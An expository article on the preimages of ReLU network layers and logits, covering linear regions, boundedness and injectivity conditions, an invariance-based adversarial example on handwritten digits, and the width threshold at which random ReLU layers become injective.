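# Preimages of neural network layers and logits: how different inputs come to share the same activations

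## Layers, logits and preimages: the basic definitions

The preimage of an activation in a neural network is the set of all inputs that produce it. An image classifier may take in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and output a thousand scores, one per class. Many different photographs necessarily share the same scores. This is often intended, since two pictures of the same dog in different light should get the same label. But it can also be a defect. Researchers have altered a handwritten 3 until it looked like a 6 without changing any of the network's activations. We can use preimages to describe both cases precisely and to locate the layer at which the difference between two inputs disappears.

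### From input to prediction

A feedforward network is a chain of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. In the notation of Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, the input is a vector $x^0$, for instance a list of pixel values. Layer $l$ first applies an affine map: it multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $A^l$ and adds a vector of biases $b^l$,

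$$z^l = A^l x^{l-1} + b^l.$$

The entries of $z^l$ are the layer's pre-activations, one per unit. Applying a nonlinear function to each entry gives the activations $x^l$, which are the next layer's input. The usual choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets all others to zero. For example, it turns the pre-activations (3, −1, 0.5) into the activations (3, 0, 0.5). Without a nonlinearity, extra layers would add nothing, because a chain of affine maps is itself an affine map.

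The last layer usually stops after the affine step. Its outputs are the logits, one score for each class (or, in a language model, for each token, a word or piece of a word). The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum, so logits of (2, 1, 0) become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, called the argmax. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so logits and probabilities give the same prediction. It does lose a little information, because adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

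### Injectivity, invariance and linear regions

A function is *injective* if it sends different inputs to different outputs. Doubling a number is injective, but squaring is not, because 3 and −3 both give 9. The *preimage* of an output is the set of all inputs that map to it, so the preimage of 9 under squaring is {−3, 3}. Under ReLU, the preimage of 2 is just 2, while the preimage of 0 is every number less than or equal to 0. A function is injective exactly when none of its preimages contains more than one point.

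An *invariance* is a change of input that leaves the output exactly the same. ReLU is invariant to adding 3 when the input is −5, since −5 and −2 both give zero, but not when the input is 5. Invariance therefore depends on the input as well as the function, and the preimage of an output contains every input that such changes can reach. Behrmann and colleagues distinguish invariance from robustness, which allows the output to change by up to a small amount ε. The two are easy to confuse in experiments, which often produce outputs that match only approximately.

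A matrix can map different inputs to the same output even without ReLU. The *nullspace* of a matrix is the set of directions that it maps to zero. For example, the one-row matrix (1 1), which adds two numbers, has the direction (1, −1) in its nullspace, because raising the first number and lowering the second by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. Any matrix with more columns than rows has such directions, so a layer with fewer units than inputs always has some.

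Each ReLU unit in a network either passes on its pre-activation or replaces it with zero. The network is therefore a single affine map on the set of all inputs that share a pattern of active units. This set is called a *linear region*, and it is a polytope, a convex set with flat sides, which here may be unbounded. For example, one ReLU unit acting on one number has two linear regions, the positive numbers and the non-positive numbers.

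Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of "linear region" in use, no two of them equivalent. The definitions differ on whether regions are based on the pattern of active units or on the function the network computes, and on whether regions with no volume count. A small example network in the paper has 3, 4, 5 or 7 linear regions, depending on the definition. For preimages, the relevant property is the pattern of active units, because it determines which matrix, and so which nullspace, applies at a given input.

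### The layer, logit and argmax preimages

"The same output" can mean several things in a network, depending on where one looks. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), by Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and co-authors, separates three cases. Write $F_l$ for the network up to and including layer $l$, $F$ for the map from input to logits, and $D$ for the map from input to predicted class. For an input $x$:

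- the layer preimage is the set of inputs $x'$ with $F_l(x') = F_l(x)$, so that all the activations of layer $l$ agree;
- the logit preimage is the set with $F(x') = F(x)$;
- the argmax preimage is the set with $D(x') = D(x)$.

Each set contains the one before it:

$$\text{layer preimage} \subseteq \text{logit preimage} \subseteq \text{argmax preimage}.$$

The activations at each layer determine everything the network computes after them. If two inputs have equal activations at layer $l$, they also have equal activations at every later layer, the same logits and the same predicted class. The preimage at layer 3 therefore lies inside the preimage at layer 4.

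The example network of Stargalla and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. It takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and has no biases. The first layer has three units, with pre-activations $x$, $y$ and $−y$ and activations $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. The second layer has pre-activations $−h_1 + h_2 − h_3$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, and the output is the first activation of that layer minus the second plus the third. Adding a second logit that always equals zero makes the network a classifier. The input (2, 1) then has the following preimages.

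| Held fixed | Value at (2, 1) | All inputs that share it |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer activations | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1) alone |
| Second-layer activations | (0, 1, 0) | the half-line y = 1, x ≥ 1 |
| Logits | (−1, 0) | that half-line together with x = 1, y ≥ 1 |
| Predicted class | second class | every point with x > 0 and y > 0 |

The preimage starts as a point and becomes a half-line, then an L-shaped pair of half-lines, then a quarter of the plane. At the second layer, a ReLU unit whose pre-activation is $y − x$ outputs zero, which removes the only remaining information about $x$. At the logits, the final subtraction merges inputs that the second layer had kept apart, such as (2, 1) and (1, 2). The argmax then keeps only which of two numbers is larger. The corner of the L lies on the line $x = y$, where the pattern of active units changes and a different affine map applies.

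### Why a lost distinction stays lost

Once two inputs have the same activations at some layer, later layers cannot separate them, whatever their weights, because a function returns only one value for each argument. Behrmann and colleagues note that the composition of two injective maps is injective, whereas a non-injective map followed by an injective one is still non-injective. They therefore study layers one at a time, but warn that a layer that would merge some vectors loses no information if the previous layer never produces those vectors. For example, applying ReLU twice loses no more than applying it once, since the second ReLU receives only values that are already zero or positive.

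The argument also assumes that layer $l$ is the only route from the input to later layers. Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry values past a layer and add them back in later. In these networks, the activations at a given depth have to include the values that skip the layer, or the conclusion does not follow.

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, state a statistical counterpart. Let $Y$ be the true label and $h_j$ the activations of layer $j$, and let $I(Y; h_j)$ be their mutual information, which measures how much knowing the activations reduces one's uncertainty about the label. For any later layer $i$,

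$$I(Y; X) \ge I(Y; h_j) \ge I(Y; h_i) \ge I(Y; \hat{Y}),$$

where $X$ is the input and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction. Information about the label that one layer loses is gone for all the layers above it. This is a weaker kind of statement than the one about preimages, because it concerns averages over a distribution of inputs and only the information that bears on the label. A layer can merge a great many inputs and still satisfy the first inequality with equality, provided that, for each label, all the inputs it merges have the same probability of carrying that label.

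Merging inputs can even help later layers. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes a layer as folding its input space. Its simplest example is the map that takes the absolute value of each of two coordinates. This map lays the four quadrants of the plane on top of one another, so (3, 2), (−3, 2), (3, −2) and (−3, −2) all go to the same point. Two ReLU units per coordinate are enough to compute it, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Whatever the next layers compute on the folded plane then applies to all four quadrants, and repeated folding lets a deep network compute a function with exponentially many linear regions from comparatively few units. However, later layers cannot recover the signs of the original coordinates.

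### Which differences should disappear

A classifier must eventually discard some of the differences between its inputs. For example, a change in lighting or viewpoint alters nearly every pixel of a photograph but not its subject. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, describe a common hypothesis that learned representations collapse such differences. Tishby and Zaslavsky go further and argue that hidden layers must compress the input for a network to generalise from a finite sample.

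That last claim is too strong if compression means that hidden layers must merge inputs exactly. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier out of invertible steps, so one can recover the input from any layer before the final averaging and projection onto the classes. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with a thousand classes, it had a top-1 error of 24.7%, the same as an ordinary 50-layer ResNet, though with about seven times as many parameters. A version closer in size to the ordinary networks had an error of 26.7%, against 25.2% for the comparable non-invertible model. Good classification does not require a network to destroy information in its middle layers. The invertible network does shrink many differences between inputs as they pass through its layers, and Behrmann and colleagues point out that this makes its inverse very unstable, because inputs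 that are far apart can have distinct but very close activations.

A large preimage is a fault only if it contains inputs that differ in ways that should affect the answer. The altered 3 is an example of this fault. Behrmann and colleagues took a simple network with 100 ReLU units in its first layer and changed the image of a 3 into a 6, and separately into a 4, while keeping every first-layer activation exactly the same. All three images lie in one layer preimage. Since each layer preimage lies inside a logit preimage, the network has to give all three the same label. An image in MNIST, the usual collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so the first layer's weight matrix has 100 rows and 784 columns. Its nullspace has at least 684 dimensions, which leaves a great deal of room to change the image without changing the activations.

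### How the idea developed

Mahendran and Vedaldi cite algorithms from 1986 and 1989 for running a network backwards, and their contribution was to apply the idea to the large image classifiers of the 2010s. They started with random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until its activations at a chosen layer were close to those of a reference photograph. A penalty kept the result looking like a natural image. From the 1,000 logits of one photograph they obtained several visibly different images. Reconstructions of a flamingo from the deepest layers showed several copies of the bird, or parts of it, at various positions and sizes. When they relaxed the penalty, the activations still matched closely, but the images hardly resembled photographs. Their follow-up, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2015), used one such search method for several kinds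 of visualisation.

Such a search finds individual inputs whose activations approximately match, but it cannot show the shape of the whole preimage. *The Preimage of Rectifier Network Activities* (Carlsson, Azizpour and colleagues, 2017) gave a procedure for computing the complete preimage from the weights of a fully connected ReLU network. In general, the preimage consists of flat pieces joined together, possibly in several branches, as in the L-shaped example above. Behrmann and colleagues then found computer-checkable conditions that determine whether the preimage of a given ReLU layer output is a single point, a bounded polytope or an unbounded set.

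The same group connected this to adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to make a model fail. In the familiar kind, a tiny change to an image flips the prediction because the network is too sensitive. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* describes the opposite failure, excessive invariance, in which the content changes but the output does not. The altered 3 from the experiment by Behrmann and colleagues is an example. Both failures are errors about which differences matter, but a defence against the first may not help with the second.

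Later work returned to the exact computations. Dokmanic, de Hoop and co-authors (2020) established when a ReLU layer is injective on its whole input space. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) described how to compute complete preimages for networks with piecewise-affine activation functions. A similar method already existed, but the 2023 paper suggested that researchers in formal methods had not appreciated it, and filled a small technical gap so that it would apply to ReLU networks.

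## The set of inputs that one ReLU layer cannot tell apart

The weights and biases of a single ReLU layer directly determine the equations and inequalities that define a preimage. A layer with $m$ units and $d$ inputs has activations $y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + b)$, where $A$ is the $m \times d$ weight matrix and $b$ is the bias vector. Row $a_i$ of $A$ holds the weights of unit $i$, whose pre-activation is $a_i \cdot x + b_i$.

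### Equations from active units, inequalities from inactive units

The activation of an active unit fixes its pre-activation exactly, whereas an activation of zero shows only that the pre-activation was zero or less. Behrmann and colleagues therefore write the layer as a mixed system:

$$a_i \cdot x + b_i = y_i \quad \text{if } y_i > 0, \qquad\qquad a_i \cdot x + b_i \le 0 \quad \text{if } y_i = 0.$$

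The preimage of $y$ is the set of inputs that satisfy all $m$ conditions.

The inputs at which a unit's pre-activation is zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Carlsson (2019), in *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks*, describes the equation of an active unit as this hyperplane shifted parallel to itself until the pre-activation equals $y_i$. The inequality of an inactive unit allows everything on one side of the unshifted hyperplane. The preimage is the overlap of all these sets, which is a convex polytope. Because it is convex, if two images give the same first-layer activations, so does any blend of them, such as 30% of one and 70% of the other. This need not hold for several layers together, as the L-shaped logit preimage in the earlier example shows.

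Each independent equation removes one dimension. If $N$ units are active, the equations leave $d - N$ free dimensions, or more if some of the active rows are linear combinations of others. The free directions form the nullspace of the active rows. The inequalities limit how far an input can move in these directions, but they rarely reduce the number of free dimensions. If every inactive unit has a strictly negative pre-activation, a short enough step in any free direction keeps all of them negative, so the preimage extends in every free direction.

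The inequalities come from the flat part of ReLU. Leaky ReLU, a common variant, multiplies negative pre-activations by a small positive number instead of setting them to zero, so every unit gives an equation. Behrmann and colleagues argue that such functions only replace invariance with robustness, since differences among negative pre-activations shrink instead of disappearing. Many differences also shrink in the invertible i-RevNet.

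### A layer with three units

Consider a layer with two inputs, three units with weight rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and no biases. Its pre-activations are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_1 - x_2$.

| Activations | Conditions on the input | Preimage |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | the point (1, 2) |
| (2, 0, 0) | x₁ = 2, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | the segment x₁ = 2, −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0 |
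| (0, 0, 3) | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ = −3 | the segment from (−3, 0) to (0, −3) |
| (0, 0, 0) | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | the origin alone |
| (1, 2, 3) | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, x₁ + x₂ = −3 | empty |

For the activations (1, 2, 0), two equations determine both inputs, and the inequality holds automatically. For (2, 0, 0), the only equation fixes $x_1$, and the two inactive units limit $x_2$ to the range from −2 to 0, because the second unit would become active above 0 and the third below −2. The inputs (2, 0), (2, −1) and (2, −2) therefore all have the same activations. No input gives (1, 2, 3), since the three pre-activations always add up to zero.

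The activations (0, 0, 0) impose no equations, which would usually leave a two-dimensional set of inputs, but here the inequalities allow only one point. This is possible because all three pre-activations are exactly zero at that point.

Without the third unit, the preimage of the activations (2, 0) is the ray $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 \le 0$, and the preimage of (0, 0) is the quadrant where neither input is positive. So the third unit matters even when its activation is zero, because its inequality cuts the ray down to a segment and the quadrant down to a point.

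The two-unit layer is a case of a general result. Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023), in *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers*, consider layers with as many units as inputs and an invertible weight matrix. They show that the preimage of $y$ is

$$\Big\{A^{-1}(y-b) - \sum_{i:\, y_i = 0} \alpha_i a_i^* \;:\; \alpha_i \ge 0\Big\},$$

where $a_i^*$ is column $i$ of $A^{-1}$. Subtracting a multiple of $a_i^*$ lowers the pre-activation of unit $i$ and leaves all the others unchanged. The preimage is therefore a cone with one dimension for each zero activation. In a layer with ten inputs and ten units, four of them inactive, it would be a four-dimensional cone. Every preimage in such a layer is either a single point or unbounded, so a segment like the one in the table requires more units than inputs.

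Whether a layer gives different inputs the same output also depends on which inputs can occur. If the three-unit layer follows another ReLU layer, its inputs are never negative. The segment of inputs that produce (2, 0, 0) then shrinks to the single point (2, 0), and no two possible inputs share an output. *Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024) studies injectivity on the bounded sets in which data lie.

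### When a preimage is bounded

Whether a preimage is bounded depends on the directions of the weight rows. *Principles of Neural Network Architecture Design* (Behrmann, 2019) defines a matrix as *omnidirectional* if every open half-space with the origin on its boundary contains at least one of the matrix's rows. Equivalently, for every direction $v$, some row $a_i$ satisfies $a_i \cdot v > 0$.

Suppose an input at which no unit is active moves in a direction $v$. If some row has a positive product with $v$, that unit's pre-activation rises at a constant rate until it passes zero and the input leaves the preimage. If no row has a positive product with $v$, no unit ever becomes active and the preimage continues forever in that direction. In the three-unit example, moving right eventually activates the first unit, moving up activates the second, and moving in any direction that goes neither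 right nor up activates the third. The three rows are therefore omnidirectional. The first two rows alone are not, because moving in the direction (−1, −1) activates neither unit.

If some units are active, an input can move only within the nullspace of their rows without changing their activations. Let $k$ be the dimension of this nullspace. What counts is the part of each inactive row that lies in it, so Behrmann and colleagues project the inactive rows onto the nullspace, which gives a matrix $\bar{A}$ with $k$ columns. Their theorem divides the non-empty preimages as follows:

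- If $k = 0$, the preimage is a single point.
- If $k > 0$, the preimage is bounded exactly when $\bar{A}$ is omnidirectional, and otherwise it is unbounded.
- A bounded preimage with $k > 0$ is a single point exactly when some set of inactive units has omnidirectional projected rows and all their boundaries meet at one point. The boundary of a unit here means the points of the remaining $k$-dimensional space at which its pre-activation is zero.

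For the output (2, 0, 0), the active row is (1, 0) and its nullspace is the vertical direction. The inactive rows (0, 1) and (−1, −1) project onto this direction as 1 and −1, which have opposite signs, so the preimage is bounded. Their boundaries are at $x_2 = 0$ and $x_2 = -2$, so the preimage is the line segment between them. For (0, 0, 0), the three boundary lines all pass through the origin, which is the only point in the preimage.

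That coincidence disappears if the biases change slightly. With a bias of −1 on the third unit, the preimage of (0, 0, 0) is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). With a bias of +1, no input makes all three units inactive. In $k$ free dimensions, the inequalities can single out one input only if at least $k + 1$ boundaries meet at one point. Behrmann and colleagues conclude that, unless someone designs the layer for it, single-point preimages occur in practice only when the equations already determine the input.

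The theorem also implies that every preimage is bounded if the rows of $A$ together are omnidirectional, since moving in any direction raises some pre-activation. A simple way to build such a matrix is to take rows that span the input space and add their negatives. Training does not guarantee omnidirectional rows. Behrmann maps the preimages for another layer with three units and two inputs, which had learned to separate points from two circles. The input plane contains regions with single-point, bounded and unbounded preimages, so the layer's rows cannot be omnidirectional.

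### A test by rank and linear programming

There are infinitely many half-spaces to check, so Behrmann and colleagues use an equivalent condition on the convex hull of the rows, the smallest convex set that contains them all. A matrix is omnidirectional exactly when the origin lies strictly inside this hull. In the example, the hull is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the origin is its centre. Without the third row, the hull is the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which does not contain the origin. A hull needs at least $k + 1$ corners to have an interior in $k$ dimensions, so an omnidirectional matrix must have more rows than columns.

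This leads to an algorithm with three steps:

1. Compute the rank of the active rows. If it equals the number of inputs, the preimage is a single point.
2. Otherwise, project the inactive rows onto the nullspace of the active ones. If there are no more than $k$ inactive rows, the preimage is unbounded.
3. Otherwise, look for weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 and combine the projected rows to zero. If such weights exist, the preimage is bounded; if not, it is unbounded.

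The last step is a linear program, a problem with linear constraints and a linear objective, for which fast solvers exist. For (1, 2, 0), the algorithm stops at the rank test. For (2, 0, 0), it finds weights of ½ and ½ on the projected rows 1 and −1, so the preimage is bounded. Without the third unit, there is only one projected row in one dimension, so the algorithm stops at the second step and reports that the preimage is unbounded. For (0, 0, 0), weights of ⅓ each show that the preimage is bounded, but the algorithm does not detect that it is a single point, because it checks for a single point only with the rank test.

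The linear program can give the wrong answer when the origin lies exactly on the edge of the hull, a case Behrmann and colleagues exclude by assumption. For a layer with rows (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) and no biases, the preimage of (0, 0, 0) is the unbounded ray $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 \le 0$. Yet weights of ½, ½ and 0 combine the rows to zero, so the algorithm would report a bounded preimage. The assumption is reasonable for trained weights, which seldom line up so exactly. Their proof of the hull condition also suggests a stricter test that would avoid the assumption by requiring the projected rows to span the nullspace and every weight to be strictly positive.

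The algorithm classifies the preimage of one activation vector without describing its full shape. Computing the whole preimage for a fully connected layer is much harder, and Carlsson calls it intractable because the computation required grows exponentially with the input dimension. The algorithm also doesn't determine whether a layer is injective on all inputs. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that this problem is coNP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

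### Preimages in layers trained on handwritten digits

Behrmann and colleagues applied the algorithm to a network trained on MNIST. They gave its first layer 3,500 units so that about 784, the number of pixels in an image, would often be active. They classified the first-layer preimages of the test images by the number of active units. Below 723 active units, every preimage was unbounded. Between 723 and 784, some were bounded and others unbounded. With 784 or more, they took the preimage to be a single point, which is correct if at least 784 of the active rows are linearly independent.

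The preimages are unbounded because of how the inactive units' rows are arranged, not because there are too few of them. An image with 600 active units has 2,900 inactive ones. If the active rows are independent, they leave 184 free dimensions, and 185 suitably placed rows would be enough to bound the preimage. When the preimage is unbounded, the inactive rows, projected onto the free dimensions, must leave some direction uncovered. A single unbounded preimage also implies that all 3,500 rows together are not omnidirectional, so the pixels can be changed in some direction, arbitrarily far, without raising any pre-activation in the layer.

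This kind of change may soon push an image out of the valid range, since pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Every preimage is bounded within that range, so the practical question is how different its members can look. Behrmann and colleagues tried to alter images whose preimages were bounded even without the pixel limits, and could make only imperceptible changes. Boundedness itself may not be what protected these images, because bounded preimages occurred only with at least 723 active units, when the equations had already fixed nearly everything visible.

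The altered 3 described earlier came from a much narrower network, with ten hidden layers of 100 units each. To make the alteration as easy as possible, Behrmann and colleagues searched the test set for images with the fewest active units in the first layer, which gave them a 3 and a 4. Let $y^*$ be the first-layer activations of the chosen image, and let $c$ be an image from another class, such as a 6. They then solved the linear program

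$$\max_x \; c \cdot x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{ReLU}(Ax + b) = y^*, \quad 0 \le x_j \le 1 \text{ for every pixel } j,$$

with the ReLU condition written as the equations and inequalities above. The objective makes the image as bright as possible where the 6 is bright, and the constraints keep it inside the preimage. With a 6 and then a 4 as the target, this produced the two altered versions of the 3. By convexity, the intermediate images in a gradual fade from the 3 to either of them also have the same activations.

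Most of the freedom in this layer comes from the 684 or more nullspace directions of its weight matrix, which are lost before ReLU acts. Vallin and colleagues show how to separate this loss from the loss caused by ReLU in a layer with fewer units than inputs and independent weight rows. The layer in effect projects the input onto the subspace spanned by its weight rows, and ReLU then merges points only within that subspace. Inactive units add to the 684 directions, so an image with 40 active units would have at least 744. Leaky ReLU would remove the added directions but leave the original 684. Without pixel limits, every preimage of this layer is unbounded, because there are always fewer inactive units than free dimensions.

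The experiment does not show how often such alterations are possible, because Behrmann and colleagues chose images that activated few units and did not count how many other images they could alter in the same way.

### Free directions and real inputs

Counting free directions also gives them all equal weight, although real inputs may hardly vary in some of them. If natural images never differ in a certain direction, a layer can ignore that direction without mapping two such images to the same activations. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters in nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights to one patch of its input at a time. For each layer, they sampled patches from real images and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct each patch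 from the layer's activations at that location. They report the fraction of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers, where 1 means perfect reconstruction.

The number of free directions alone is a poor predictor of how much the decoder recovers. Four layers of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, each have 128 units that take a patch of 1,152 numbers as input, which leaves at least 1,024 free directions per patch. Yet the recovered fractions were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. Spiridonov and colleagues counted the directions needed to account for 98% of the variance in the patches. That number divided by the number of units was a better predictor. When there were fewer of these directions than units, the decoder recovered almost everything, at any depth in the network.

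These fractions are lower bounds on what is recoverable, because a more powerful decoder can reconstruct more. They also apply to single patches. Neighbouring patches overlap, so the activations at one location can supply some of the information missing from those at another. A high fraction also does not rule out a large preimage, because the decoder is given only activations from ordinary images, whereas the altered 3 was found by deliberately searching outside them.

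Spiridonov and colleagues also tested the effect of inactive units. They gave a layer random weights and adjusted its biases until each unit was active as often as in the trained network. The recovered fraction tended to be lower than with random weights alone, as expected if fewer active units leave fewer equations to determine the input.

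## When a ReLU layer loses no information

A ReLU layer loses no information if it is injective. Injectivity is a condition on all outputs, while the algorithm in the previous section tests the preimage of one output at a time. Whether a layer is injective depends on the number of units per input, the arrangement of the weight rows, the biases, and the inputs that can occur.

### The spanning condition

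Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2021), in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, give an exact condition for a layer without biases. The layer is injective if and only if, for every input $x$, the rows with

$$a_i \cdot x \ge 0$$

span the input space, which means that every vector in the space is a linear combination of them. These are the rows of the active units, together with those of any units whose pre-activation is exactly zero.

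The condition is necessary because, if these rows do not span the input space at some input, some nonzero direction is orthogonal to all of them. All the other units have strictly negative pre-activations at that input, so a short enough step in that direction changes no activations, as in the previous section.

The condition is also sufficient. Suppose it holds and inputs $p$ and $q$ have the same activations. Take any unit whose pre-activation is zero or more at the midpoint of $p$ and $q$. If the unit is active at $p$ and $q$, its pre-activations there are equal. If it is inactive at both, neither pre-activation is positive, but their average is at least zero, so both are zero. Either way, the unit's row is orthogonal to $p - q$. These rows span the space, and only the zero vector is orthogonal to a spanning set, so $p = q$.

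The earlier layer with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) fails the test at the input (2, −1). Only the first row has a non-negative product with this input, and one row cannot span a plane. The three rows are omnidirectional, so every preimage is bounded, but injectivity requires enough active units to determine the input completely.

Testing the condition at one input takes a single rank computation. Testing it everywhere is much harder, because the units' boundaries cut the input space into wedges, and the number of wedges can grow exponentially. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* proves that the problem is coNP-complete, even if each unit has at most two non-zero weights and no bias. If a standard conjecture about computation holds, the worst-case running time of any exact algorithm is exponential in the number of units and inputs.

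### Why two units per input are necessary

A layer that meets the spanning condition has at least $2d$ units, where $d$ is the input dimension. Let $v$ be a direction that is not orthogonal to any row. The rows with a positive inner product with $v$ must span the input space, so there are at least $d$ of them. The same holds for $-v$. No row can have a positive inner product with both, so there are at least $2d$ rows, one for each unit.

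Puthawala and colleagues show how to build an injective layer with exactly this many. Take any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $B$ and a diagonal matrix $D$ with positive entries, and stack

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} B \\ -DB \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of $B$ then has a partner that points in the opposite direction, possibly with a different length. When one row's pre-activation is negative, its partner's is positive, so the two activations determine the size and sign of the row's product with the input. If $B$ and $D$ are identity matrices, the layer outputs ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and subtracting the second from the first recovers $x$. For example, the input (2, −1) has the activations (2, 0, 0, 1). Adding the two halves instead gives the absolute values, which is the folding map described earlier.

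With exactly $2d$ units, this is the only possible form, apart from the order of the rows. If some row had no opposite partner, one could take a hyperplane through the origin that contains that row and tilt it slightly, so that the row falls on one side and fewer than $d$ rows are on the other. A wider layer can add any other rows to the pairs, because extra units cannot merge inputs that the paired units already separate.

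Puthawala and colleagues tried the construction in an image generator that turns 256 random numbers into a picture of a face. The standard version already had layers that doubled the dimension, but without the paired weights these were not injective. When the generator had paired weights, a second network trained to recover the 256 numbers matched their true distribution better. The squared distance between the two distributions fell from 33.85 to 18.59 on one collection of faces and from 19.63 to 9.87 on another. A common error score for picture quality fell from 50.6 to 39.3 on the first collection but rose from 47.2 to 61.2 on the second.

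### Random weights: typical inputs and the worst one

Designers rarely pair weights in this way. Networks usually start training with random weights, so a natural question is how wide a random layer must be to lose no information. The standard model draws every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution and sets the biases to zero.

For a single input chosen without looking at the weights, slightly more than two units per input dimension are enough. Each unit is active with probability ½, so about $m/2$ of the $m$ units are active. Any $d$ Gaussian rows are linearly independent with probability 1, so the preimage is a single point when at least $d$ units are active. For example, a layer with 784 input dimensions, the size of an MNIST image, and 2.1 units per dimension has about 1,646 units. On average 823 of them are active, with a standard deviation of about 20. A fixed image therefore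 has at least 784 active units with a probability of about 97%, and this probability approaches 1 for larger layers with the same ratio.

Injectivity requires the same of every input, including those that someone picks after seeing the weights. Let $H(u)$ be the number of active units in direction $u$. Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, gives a short proof that, with probability 1, the random layer is injective exactly when

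$$\min_u H(u) \ge d.$$

Only the direction with the fewest active units matters.

One way to find a bad direction is to average all the weight rows and reverse the sign. Because each row contributes to the average, the rows tend to point slightly towards it, so fewer than half the units are active in the opposite direction. For a layer with 2.1 units per input, a formula from Puthawala and colleagues gives only about 0.51 active units per input. That is roughly 400 active units in the MNIST-sized layer, where 784 are necessary.

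They also tested this on images. With 2.1 units per input, two MNIST digits met the spanning condition, so their activations determined them exactly. The reversed average, which looks like random noise, did not meet it. Images that blended a digit with enough of this noise also failed the condition, and each shared its activations with infinitely many nearby images. When the researchers added noise to the activations and searched for the input by gradient descent, the reconstructions of these blends were visibly worse.

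### The search for the exact threshold

For random layers, the reversed-average argument rules out injectivity below about 3.4 units per input. Puthawala and colleagues also found a sufficient width. If a layer is not injective, some direction leaves at least $m - d + 1$ units inactive. An exact formula gives the probability that some direction leaves a particular set of $m - d + 1$ units inactive. Multiplying this probability by the number of possible sets gives an upper bound on the probability that the layer is not injective. This bound tends to zero when there are at least 10.5 units per input, but it is loose because it counts overlapping events separately.

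Later work lowered the sufficient width to 9.091 and conjectured an exact threshold of about 8.34. Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, explain where that number came from. As the input varies, the pre-activations of a random layer form a random $d$-dimensional subspace of the $m$-dimensional space. The layer fails to be injective if this subspace contains a non-zero vector with fewer than $d$ positive coordinates. Such vectors form a union of cones. No exact formula gives the probability that a random subspace meets this union, but there is one for the average Euler characteristic of the intersection. The Euler characteristic is a number that describes a set's shape. For a single convex cone, it can be defined to be 1 if the subspace meets the cone and 0 if not. The conjecture assumed that the average Euler characteristic would also give the threshold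 for the whole union.

Maillard and colleagues proved that a random ReLU layer is injective with probability approaching 1 above about 7.65 units per input. They used Gordon's min–max theorem, which bounds a minimum involving a full random matrix by the minimum in a simpler problem with only a few random vectors. Between 7.65 and 8.34 units per input, the intersection is almost always empty, yet its average Euler characteristic is exponentially large. Rare weight matrices must therefore account for most of the average, so it is a poor guide to a typical matrix.

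Maillard and colleagues also made their own prediction, using the replica method from statistical physics. Physicists know the problem of minimising $H(u)$ as the spherical perceptron, where the number of active units is the energy. To study the minima, they take several low-energy directions for the same random weights and make an assumption about the angles between them. The simplest assumption, that all pairs form the same angle, gives 7.65 again. Allowing an unlimited hierarchy of angles gives a threshold between 6.6979 and 6.6982. The method has a good record in physics, but it did not prove the result.

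Xie supplied the proof. There is a single threshold $\alpha_\star$ such that, as the dimensions grow, the probability of injectivity tends to 0 for any fixed ratio below it and to 1 for any fixed ratio above it. The theorem leaves open what happens at exactly $\alpha_\star$ units per input. The proof has three main steps:

1. Replace the minimum of $H(u)$ by a weighted average over all directions, in which directions with few active units count most. Increasing a parameter $\beta$ brings this "soft minimum" closer to the true one.
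2. Compute the limit of the soft minimum for large layers. A comparison between layers of slightly different dimensions bounds it from one side. A gradual change from the original problem to one with a built-in hierarchy of angles bounds it from the other. The two bounds agree with the replica formula.
3. Show that directions close to the worst one occupy enough of the sphere to influence the average. Otherwise the soft minimum could miss a very small set of bad directions.

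This gives a formula for the smallest number of active units per input, and $\alpha_\star$ is the width at which this number reaches 1. The transition is sharp because changing one unit's weights shifts the minimum of $H(u)$ by at most one, so the minimum varies little from one random matrix to another.

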